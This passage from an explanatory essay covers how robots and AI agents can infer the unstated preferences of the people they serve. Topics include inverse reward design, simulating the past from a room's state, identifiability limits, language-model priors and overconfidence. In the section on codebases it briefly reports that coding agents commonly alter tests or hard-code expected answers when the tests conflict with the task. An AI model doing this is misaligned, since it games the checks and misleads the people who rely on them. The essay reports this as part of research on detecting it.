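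The robot doesn't need to ask Alice about the vase, because her proxy reward doesn't mention it and so doesn't contradict the evidence that she wants it intact. In the toy-train world, the robot can carry the last battery to the train, but it should ask Alice before putting it in, since she may be saving it for a torch.

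## Which preferences can neither source reveal?

Bayes' rule limits what a robot can learn about Alice without asking her. For two candidate rewards, w₁ and w₂,

P(w₁ | evidence) / P(w₂ | evidence) = [P(w₁) / P(w₂)] × [P(evidence | w₁) / P(evidence | w₂)]

The evidence changes the odds only if the last ratio differs from 1. A proxy reward therefore separates two candidates only if Alice would have written a different proxy under each, and a room separates them only if she would have left it in a different state under each. Otherwise the odds stay at their prior values, as they did for the lava and very nearly did for the far-away vase. More data usually makes a prior matter less, but Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even infinite data doesn't do so when it cannot separate the candidates.

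### What behaviour leaves open

Skalse identifies which rewards produce the same behaviour in a noisily rational person. Some differ only by potential-based shaping, whose bonuses cancel out. Others divide reward differently among an action's possible results but keep the same average.

Suppose Alice can keep the vase in a cupboard, which is worth 0 to her, or on a shelf, where it has a 10% chance of falling. If she values a vase that stays up at 0 and one that falls at −10, the shelf is worth −1 on average. If she values them at −2 and +8 instead, the shelf is still worth 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 8 = −1. In the second case she enjoys seeing the vase fall, but she uses the shelf exactly as often as in the first.

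Confusing the two candidates is harmless in Alice's own house, because both rank all policies in the same order. But in a house with a shakier shelf, where the vase falls half the time, the first candidate gives the shelf a value of −5 and the second gives it +3. Skalse proves more generally that, for any true reward, another reward can fit the observed behaviour perfectly while giving any chosen values to the actions whose results have different probabilities in the new environment.

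Inverse reward design and RLSP both cannot distinguish between some rewards. If two rewards make Alice behave identically, she is equally likely to leave the environment in any given state under either, so RLSP cannot use the state to tell them apart. Inverse reward design cannot use her proxy reward to distinguish two rewards that give every behaviour the same average value in the training environment, because she is equally likely to write any given proxy under either.

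A second environment can help. If the robot also learns that Alice values the shaky shelf at −5, only the first candidate fits both houses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that a learned reward will transfer if the environments' transition probabilities are linearly independent. But the choice of environment matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two gridworlds with the same features and different layouts. Teaching in one produces a reward that works in both, but even unlimited teaching in the other can produce a reward that fails in the first.

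The robot could also assume from the start that a vase standing on a shelf has neither positive nor negative value. One house would then be enough, but the assumption is part of the prior.

### When the model of Alice is slightly wrong

All this assumes that Alice is noisily rational. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much less accurate the inference becomes if she deviates slightly from that model. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. For the usual models of behaviour, any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one.

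This can happen because large rewards at different times may nearly cancel. Suppose Alice declines to give up 98.5 points now for 100 points one step later. Her discount factor is 0.98, so the exchange would lose her half a point. A robot that assumes her discount factor is 0.99 calculates that she would have gained half a point, so it has to infer a dislike that she doesn't have to explain her refusal.

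Small errors in the observed behaviour can be as damaging. If Alice prefers one option to another by 0.01 points, she picks it 50.25% of the time with β = 1. A robot that underestimates this frequency by half a percentage point gets her preference backwards, and a reversed reward is at distance 1 on Skalse and Abate's scale. The error would be less serious in Alice's house than that distance suggests, because she hardly minds which option she gets and so loses very little. All of these are also worst cases over every possible reward. Skalse suggests that prior knowledge, such as knowing that only one kind of event matters, could make some of them less serious, but has only preliminary results on this.

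### Preferences or mistakes?

The robot has a harder problem if it doesn't know how Alice makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. The robot sees only the behaviour. Any reward fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, so Alice's detour round the vase could be the work of

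- someone who wants the vase whole and does what she likes best,
- someone who wants it broken and always does what she likes least, or
- someone who wants nothing and takes detours out of habit.

The formula for noisy rationality depends on the product of β and w, which stays the same if both change sign. The formula can therefore describe the second person, whose β is negative. A robot that assumes β is positive rules her out before it observes any data.

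Watching Alice in more rooms would not help, because the first two people behave identically in all of them. Preferring simple explanations would not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a few more symbols, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one. The person of habit is simpler still, since describing her takes little more than describing her behaviour. This argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and there is no settled definition of one. If the robot assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy it follows, there is a possible reward under which it loses at least half of the most it could ever lose.

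Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs a *normative assumption*, a premise about people's rewards or planners that it cannot learn from any observation of behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

The same confusion can arise between ordinary people, not just with an implausible person who always does what she likes least. Suppose Alice is playing poker with Bob. She holds four of a kind and can lose only to a straight flush. Bob has raised confidently, and she can call or fold. She may want the money, or she may hope to take Bob home and think that he would be in a good mood if he won.

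| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks Bob has the worse hand | Call | Fold |
| She thinks Bob has the better hand | Fold | Call |

Whether Alice calls or folds, both motives remain possible. Her play in earlier hands may not show which one she has, because she might have played hard so that Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. She also has good reasons not to answer honestly if asked. More options, such as raising, might separate these four cases, but a realistic account would also have to include more beliefs and motives. Her path around the vase is ambiguous too, since she may have avoided it because she likes it or because she thought it was heavy enough to trip her.

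### How much do modest assumptions restore?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They prove that, on average over the demonstrations a person might give,

squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the assumed and the actual behaviour

so halving the divergence halves the limit on the error. The proof assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguities described above. It also assumes *strong log-concavity*, and c measures how strongly this holds. Roughly, once an option has become less attractive as the reward changes, it must not become attractive again as the reward changes further in the same direction. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better.

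Hong and colleagues show that a tiny bias can cause an enormous error in the inferred reward if the second assumption does not hold. But the bias has to affect exactly the actions in the demonstrations, and they consider this case contrived. They also found a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, but many natural biases satisfied it. In gridworlds and a lunar-lander game, including a test with real people's demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

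Skalse and Abate object that the first assumption fails in most real cases and that nobody has established how often the second holds. They add that two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues partly agree, conceding that they cannot limit the loss in an unknown new environment because some environments magnify small errors in the reward. Their assumptions therefore restore much of the inference about choices people have faced, but inverse reward design is meant for environments the designer did not foresee.

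*Human irrationality* (2021) found that some biases make a person's preferences easier to infer if the robot knows about them, and that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the inference far more than the biases did. In one gridworld, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far off to notice. A robot that assumes the person has foresight concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. When a few actions fit several explanations, the model reproduces the range of explanations that people give, which would at least show a robot what to ask about.

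### Wants outside the agent's vocabulary

A better model of Alice doesn't help if the robot cannot represent what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that identifies terrain only by its colour. Suppose it records the amounts of red and green, with lava as (1, 0), grass as (0, 1) and dirt, a brown halfway between them, as (0.5, 0.5). Under any reward that gives each colour a weight, dirt is worth the average of lava and grass. If the robot learns that dirt is worth 0 to Alice and grass −1, it must value lava at +1.

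Here the robot is confidently wrong about lava rather than ignorant about it. Planning for the worst case won't protect the robot, because every candidate reward function that fits the evidence rates lava as good.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study a related problem, in which a person evaluates an AI's behaviour using features that nobody has listed. They prove that the AI doesn't need the exact list if its own features can express everything the person might value and the person's feedback covers all the combinations of features that can occur. Red and green don't meet the first condition, but a separate feature for each shade would. Alice's behaviour on dirt and grass would then give the robot no evidence about lava, so it would have no answer where it previously had a wrong one. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features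 from large pretrained models, but have not tested this.

### Conditions that nobody produced

Suppose Alice asks the robot to keep the tools in her workshop from rusting. The robot could do this very well by replacing the air with nitrogen. Her proxy gives oxygen a weight of zero, but every workshop she pictured had air in it, so the zero doesn't show whether she needs oxygen. The state of the workshop doesn't show this either, because nobody put the oxygen there and the room would contain it whether or not Alice needed it.

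Shah and colleagues' premise that a room is already much as people want it can only hold for things that people's actions affect. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves that changing a reward in any situation the observed behaviour never reaches does not affect how well it fits that behaviour. For example, Alice has never been in a room full of nitrogen, so her past behaviour is consistent with any opinion she might have about it.

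Evidence that people value oxygen does exist where oxygen is scarce. A robot that had observed a submarine would have seen that people spend a lot to have air they can breathe. In the workshop, an impact penalty might stop the robot even if it didn't know this, as long as the penalty counts changes to the air.

### A mess that its owner doesn't want

In Lindner and colleagues' example, Bob is too busy to clean his room, but a robot that knows how busy he is can still learn something from the mess. Suppose an hour of tidying subtracts 10 points from Bob's reward, and a tidy room adds either 0, 5 or 15. With β = 1, he leaves the mess with probability 0.99995 if a tidy room adds 0 points, 0.993 if it adds 5, and 0.007 if it adds 15. The mess therefore nearly rules out 15 but hardly distinguishes 0 from 5. If an hour of the robot's time subtracts only 1 point, the robot needs to distinguish them,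 because it should tidy if a tidy room adds 5 points but not if it adds 0.

A robot that wrongly assumes Bob's time is also worth 1 point an hour will reach a firmer conclusion. If it considers only 0 and 5 as possible values of tidiness to Bob, it assigns a probability of 0.98 to 0, meaning he doesn't care about tidiness. A mess therefore puts an upper limit on how much the owner values tidiness, but the robot can find that limit only if it knows what the owner would have given up to tidy.

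### Several people and unequal power

If Alice and Bob share a house, its state also depends on who gets their way. Suppose having the vase on display is worth 2 points to Alice and −6 to Bob. If their preferences counted equally, the vase would be in a cupboard. But suppose Alice makes nine out of ten decisions, so her preference has a weight of 0.9 and Bob's has a weight of 0.1. The weighted total is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−6) = 1.2, so the vase stays on display. A robot that treats the household as one person will protect this arrangement as though Bob had agreed to it.

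Even if the robot knows that two people live there, it can't work out their separate wishes from the total. Two equally powerful people who value the display at 2 and 0.4 points would also produce 1.2. Like the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, power affects how what people want shows up in what one can see. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when two agents respond to each other, observing one fixed pair of policies can be too little to recover a player's exact reward.

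Some states are not what anyone wants. If a clean kitchen is worth 3 points to each of two people and washing up is worth −4 to whoever does it, neither will wash up, although a clean kitchen would be worth 6 to them together. A robot that preserved the dirty dishes would help neither person. The general danger of inferring preferences from a state is that the method favours the status quo, even where it is unfair or people are stuck in it.

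### Wants that have changed

The state of the environment also reflects what people wanted while they were shaping it. If Alice gave up smoking last week after ten years, the robot will find ashtrays in every room and little evidence that she has stopped. The proxy rewards she wrote before quitting are out of date in the same way. Ashtrays that are still there a year later are only weak evidence that she wants them, because ignoring them takes no effort.

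*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that people's surroundings, past behaviour and life history all influence their preferences. A robot that arranges Alice's rooms may therefore change what she wants. When it looks at those rooms again, it must not mistake the changes it made for hers.

### A proxy written before the environment is known

The less the robot can learn from the state, the more it depends on what Alice put into her proxy. Marklund and colleagues, whose March 2026 paper measures the information in an objective, model a designer who writes a proxy r̂ for an agent that knows its environment ρ\* perfectly. Once the true reward r\* is fixed, the proxy is independent of the environment:

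r̂ ⊥ ρ\* | r\*

In other words, Alice writes her formula without knowing what the agent will be able to do. They compare two ways for this to go badly. An untrained robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward will rearrange the world into something nearly worthless. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold V between these two. To stay above it, the proxy must carry at least

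(1/p) × [V log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here ε is roughly the value of maximising an arbitrary reward, and p is a capable agent's chance of bringing about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over environments. With V = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

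A designer could supply that much. Marklund and colleagues get far larger numbers because they think safe outcomes are far rarer. For a coding agent, they estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to specify millions or billions of outcomes, because most would turn out to be unattainable.

Treating the proxy as evidence adds no bits to it. An agent that infers a posterior over rewards from Alice's formula once and then maximises the mean reward is still maximising a fixed reward built from her message, so the theorem applies. It also applies if the agent scores each outcome by the candidate reward that rates it lowest, since that score is fixed too. The theorem does not apply to an agent that keeps revising its reward as it works, whether from the designer's comments, her answers to questions, or the environment itself. The independence condition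 also fails if Alice tests and corrects her proxy in the environment where the agent will work.

The model is also a reason to look at the environment. Acting at random is safe in the model only because the current world is much better than an arbitrary one, which is close to what Shah and colleagues assume. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, an agent can use a proxy with very few bits to do better than acting at random, if its behaviour stays close enough to random. A proxy is therefore safer for guiding small changes than large ones.

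The least plausible assumption is that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second theorem relaxes this, but only for groups of outcomes that the agent already knows to be equally good. Real preferences are more regular. For example, someone who minds a broken vase probably also minds a broken plate. An agent with good prior knowledge of such regularities might need far less information from the designer.

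### What each kind of evidence can show

The following table assumes that the agent's model of how people behave is correct. Where it isn't, the entries are too generous.

| Tacit constraint | Evidence from a proxy reward | Evidence from the state |
|---|---|---|
| A trade-off in the training environment, such as grass against distance | A range of weights that fit the designer's choice | Something, if people's choices leave traces |
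| A hazard missing from the training environment, such as lava | Nothing | Something, if people have had to avoid it and left traces |
| A fragile object where people often pass | Nothing, unless the training environment had one | Strong evidence if it is intact |
| A fragile object where nobody passes | Nothing, unless the training environment had one | Almost nothing |
| A condition nobody produced, such as oxygen | Nothing, if every training environment had it | Nothing, except where people work to maintain it |
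| An improvement nobody had time for, such as tidying | Something, if the designer rewards it | An upper limit on its value, if the agent knows what it would have cost |
| Conflicting wishes in a shared home | The designer's wishes only | The combined effect of wishes and power |
| A want that has since changed | What the designer wanted when writing | Mostly what people wanted while shaping the state |
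| A want that the agent's features can't express | Nothing, or a confident mistake | Nothing, or a confident mistake |

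## Do language models already know what designers leave unsaid?

Almost any adult could fill in several of the "nothing" cells in that table, because they could guess without any evidence from Alice that she would mind a robot in the lava or a workshop full of nitrogen. Language models have learned from a great deal of text in which people avoid lava, apologise for broken vases and need air to breathe. Rohin Shah's visiting robot had to infer from the vases that somebody cared about them, but an engineer today could connect it to a language model and ask what might upset Alice.

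The model could also list the features that inverse reward design needs, and for plane tickets it would probably include overnight travel unprompted. People leave many preferences unstated because everyone shares them. If most unstated preferences are like that, asking the model for them would be faster than inferring them by simulating Alice's past.

General knowledge of this kind is a prior, so it matters most when the evidence can't distinguish between candidate preferences. It helps with lava, for example, because a proxy reward may reveal nothing about it. But it doesn't include what Alice tested her robot on or why her household keeps its cups on the floor.

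### Shared preferences and personal ones

Alice crossed the small room once and left the vase whole. The probability of that outcome was 0.953 if she cared about the vase and 0.119 if she didn't, a ratio of about 8. Evidence this strong affects a preference that 95% of people share, such as minding a broken vase, very differently from one that 50% share, such as keeping mugs by the kettle rather than in a cupboard.

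| Preference | Before the evidence | After evidence for it (ratio 8) | After evidence against it (ratio 1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by 95% of people | 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.70 |
| Shared by 50% of people | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

For the vase, odds of 19 to 1 become 152 to 1, and the probability rises by about 4 percentage points. For the mugs, even odds become 8 to 1, and the probability rises by 39 points. A robot that acts on the more likely answer protects the vase whichever answer the evidence favors, so it is wrong in 5 homes out of 100 whether or not it looks at the room first. With the mugs, it is wrong in 50 homes out of 100 if it guesses, and in about 11 if it looks and the evidence favors the right answer eight times out of nine.

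The challenge is therefore largely right about shared preferences, but it fails for households that differ from the usual pattern. If only 1% of households want their cups on the floor, one observation with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the probability to 0.07, a second to 0.39 and a third to 0.84. The observations have to be independent, so a cup that nobody has touched for three days counts once. A robot gets new evidence if it puts the cups away and finds them on the floor again. A language model can suggest explanations, such as a toddler who fetches her own cup or a roof that leaks, but only evidence from the house can favour one over the other. The explanation matters because a toddler's cup can stand anywhere within her reach, while a cup that catches a leak has to stay under the drip.

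Alice's tests are also specific to her. Suppose the language model gives a probability of 0.95 that she minds lava, while her formula gives lava a weight of zero. If her training map had no lava, the zero is no evidence and the probability stays at 0.95. But suppose she builds heatproof robots that collect volcanic samples, and she watched this one cross lava and kept the formula. If she would be one-eighth as likely to keep it if she minded lava as if she didn't, the probability falls to 0.70, and a second such map lowers it to 0.23. The robot needs a record of her tests to know which case applies.

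### Learning one person's rules

In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains from evidence about one person, beyond its general knowledge. The evidence is demonstrations, rather than a proxy reward or a state that somebody left behind. They defined 290 preferences for simulated homes and other rooms, including 135 about where things go and 80 about the order in which to do things. The model gets three unlabelled recordings of a person's behaviour and a vague instruction in a new scene. It has to pick the relevant preference from a list and then plan.

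In one case, the recordings show the person putting fruit (apples, oranges and a strawberry) on the bed, and a DVD and a pen on a table. Given a grape, a pencil and a banana in a new scene, GPT-4.1 put the fruit on the bed and left the pencil alone. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, put the pencil on the bed too.

GPT-5.5, which read the recordings as text, named 82.0% of placement rules correctly without demonstrations and 92.5% with them. For ordering rules, it named 18.7% correctly without demonstrations and 78.0% with them. This resembles the calculation above, since one can often guess from common sense where food belongs, but rarely whether someone cooks before cleaning. The 82.0% is still surprisingly high, because the list includes rival rules, such as fruit on the table and fruit in the fridge. The instruction or the objects in the scene may have revealed some of the answers.

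Xu and colleagues then counted how many actions they would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. GPT-5.5's plans needed 14.0 changes on average when it planned straight from the demonstrations, 7.5 when it first stated the person's preference in a sentence, and 5.0 when the researchers gave it the true preference. Stating the rule may help because a sentence such as "wash fruit before cutting it" keeps the preference and leaves out the layout of the kitchen. When it didn't state the rule first, Gemini 3.1 Pro often cut the fruit without washing it.

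Most of the improvement, however, came from asking Gemini to consider the person's preference at all. When the researchers asked it to do this but write only the plan, its error fell from 16.6 to 10.1. Writing the preference down first reduced the error further, to about 8. Alice can also read the written preference and correct it before the robot acts.

A rule-following program generated all the demonstrations, so they contain none of the lapses and exceptions in real people's behavior. The researchers also selected the relevant recordings for the model, whereas a household robot would have to find them among months of other activity.

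### Extending a reward to new objects

A learned reward can also fail because it describes the objects in the demonstrations but not the reason for choosing them. Someone who packs a paintbrush for an art class would presumably want modelling clay packed too, but a reward learned from paintbrushes gives clay an arbitrary value. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations, as Xu and colleagues do, and uses a language model to supply the missing reason.

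The language model first compares what the person did with what an ordinary controller would have done in the same scene, and summarises the difference as an intent, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets new objects, the model decides which of them serve that intent. It matches each of those to an object from training and marks the others as irrelevant. The robot then scores a new trajectory ξ′ with the old reward R:

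new reward(ξ′) = R(f(ξ′))

Here f replaces each new object with its match, so the robot earns the same reward for packing clay as for packing a paintbrush. The reward function itself doesn't change.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks for a robot arm, with a pool of more than 50 objects. They compared pairs of trajectories and measured how often the reward was higher for the one the person would prefer. Their method did 20% better than the next-best one on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7% better on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. Matching objects by appearance confused paintbrushes with broomsticks, and matching by name confused them with toothbrushes. The most relevant comparison, which used the same language model without the inferred intent, also did worse, mainly because it missed objects that belonged. The model's general knowledge about clay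 was not enough without evidence of what the person was packing for. The method also favoured the right objects in tests on a real arm.

The demonstrations can still fit more than one intent. If the person packed a paintbrush because they wanted *painting* supplies, the clay should stay behind. The method selects one description and acts on it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not calibrate its confidence or abstain when the intent is uncertain.

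### A codebase as a lived-in room

Little work has studied language-model agents that infer constraints from the state people have left an environment in. The closest work is on software. A repository (a project's code and usually the history of its changes) is full of conventions that nobody mentions when they ask for a new feature.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RepoNorm, a system that looks for these conventions before an agent starts work. In one project, it found that two functions for picking an item from a list returned a special "undefined" value when the list was empty. It tentatively inferred that every function that reduces a list to a single value does this, then searched for exceptions. The function that adds up a list returns zero when the list is empty, so RepoNorm narrowed the rule to functions that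 *select* an item. It also didn't count two of the supporting functions as independent evidence, because they shared the same underlying code.

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past has to infer how a room came to look as it does, whereas RepoNorm can use a record of how the code changed. If programmers kept a behaviour when they rewrote the code around it, they probably meant to keep it.

He et al. tested RepoNorm with three coding models on 121 tasks. It raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's compliance with norms that the task description didn't mention from 52.1% to 61.3%. With ordinary generated documentation of the same projects, compliance was 52.4%, so describing the code didn't replace listing what to preserve. The other two models improved by about 6 percentage points each with RepoNorm. Even with RepoNorm, DeepSeek passed every functional test and met every norm on only 8.3% of tasks, up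 from 3.3%.

Some of the norms were written down in contributors' guides, so part of this improvement came from reading the norms rather than inferring them. RepoNorm also doesn't model why programmers chose one option over another, so it could treat a widespread accident as a convention.

Treating a given objective as fallible evidence of intent is rarer still. Software tests are a kind of proxy reward, and agents commonly alter the tests or hard-code the expected answers when the tests conflict with the task description. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that writes a formal specification from the description and the code, without seeing the tests. The system then uses the proof checker Lean to look for a proof that no program could satisfy both the specification and the tests. This can expose a bad proxy, but unlike inverse reward design, it doesn't use the tests to infer what their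 author wanted. Benchmarks of unstated requirements, such as Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's, plant clues for an agent to find by exploring, and score whether the agent meets the requirement, not what it inferred.

### Uncertainty that nobody can see

With an explicit posterior, Alice could see that the robot's probability that she minds lava was 0.95 both before and after it read her formula. She would then know that the robot was relying on a general assumption, and could correct it if her robot was heatproof. If a language model only answers that she minds lava, she can't tell whether the answer comes from her own choices or from other people's.

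The distinction matters because a model may fall back on general assumptions even when it has evidence about the individual. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), models recommended one of three flights to a simulated user in each of five rounds, and were told after each round which flight the user wanted. After the last round, the models chose correctly for 37% to 58% of new sets of flights, compared with 47% for people and 81% for a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that models not trained for this task often assumed that everyone wants the cheapest flight. The models included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, so current models may well do better.

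Gemma 2 9B, a small model, improved from 37% to 61% when Qiu and colleagues trained it on the correct answers, and to 76% when they trained it on the Bayesian program's guesses. Those guesses were often wrong in early rounds, but they were reasonable given how little evidence the program had.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, then used linear probes to look inside these models for something like a posterior. The probes are simple formulas fitted to predict the Bayesian program's probabilities from the network's internal activity. They worked fairly well in the middle layers, and changing the activity there partly changed the recommendations. In the model trained on correct answers, the probes found more information about the user than the model used in its recommendations. An agent may therefore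 fail to act on a preference even when it contains the relevant information.

Tsvilodub and colleagues needed the exact posterior to train the probes. They could calculate it because each user had only four preferences with five possible values, but nobody has it for a real household.

Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem either. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave a confidence for each of four answers, only one of which could be right. These confidences should have added up to 100%, but the average total ranged from about 135% to 315%, depending on the method and on whether the user or the model had supplied the answer.

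A robot can't plan reliably with numbers like these. In Alice's small room, the detour scores 2 points less than the straight route before counting the vase, which the straight route breaks. A broken vase loses her 5 points if she minds, so the detour is better if the probability that she minds is above 0.4. A model might be 90% confident that she minds and, when asked separately, 70% confident that she doesn't. The first answer favours the detour, but the second implies a probability of 0.30 that she minds, which favours the straight route. Rescaling the two confidences to add up to 100% gives a probability of 0.56 that she minds, but this isn't guaranteed to be right.

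Planning for the worst case and choosing questions by information gain are both difficult because they need a set of candidate rewards with believable probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but was still useful for ranking cases. An agent could use such a ranking to decide which doubts to raise with Alice first. To decide whether a doubt is worth interrupting her, it would have to recalibrate its confidence scores against cases with known answers.

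Another option is to do the calculation outside the language model. *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes a system in which a language model proposes questions and scores how plausible each reply would be, and a separate probabilistic model uses the scores to update its estimate of the user's preferences. Alice's robot could work the same way. A language model would list what she might care about and estimate how common each preference is, and the robot would use Bayes' rule to update those estimates with the evidence from her formula and her rooms. People could then inspect the posterior, though its accuracy would depend on the language model's estimates and the assumptions about how Alice behaves.
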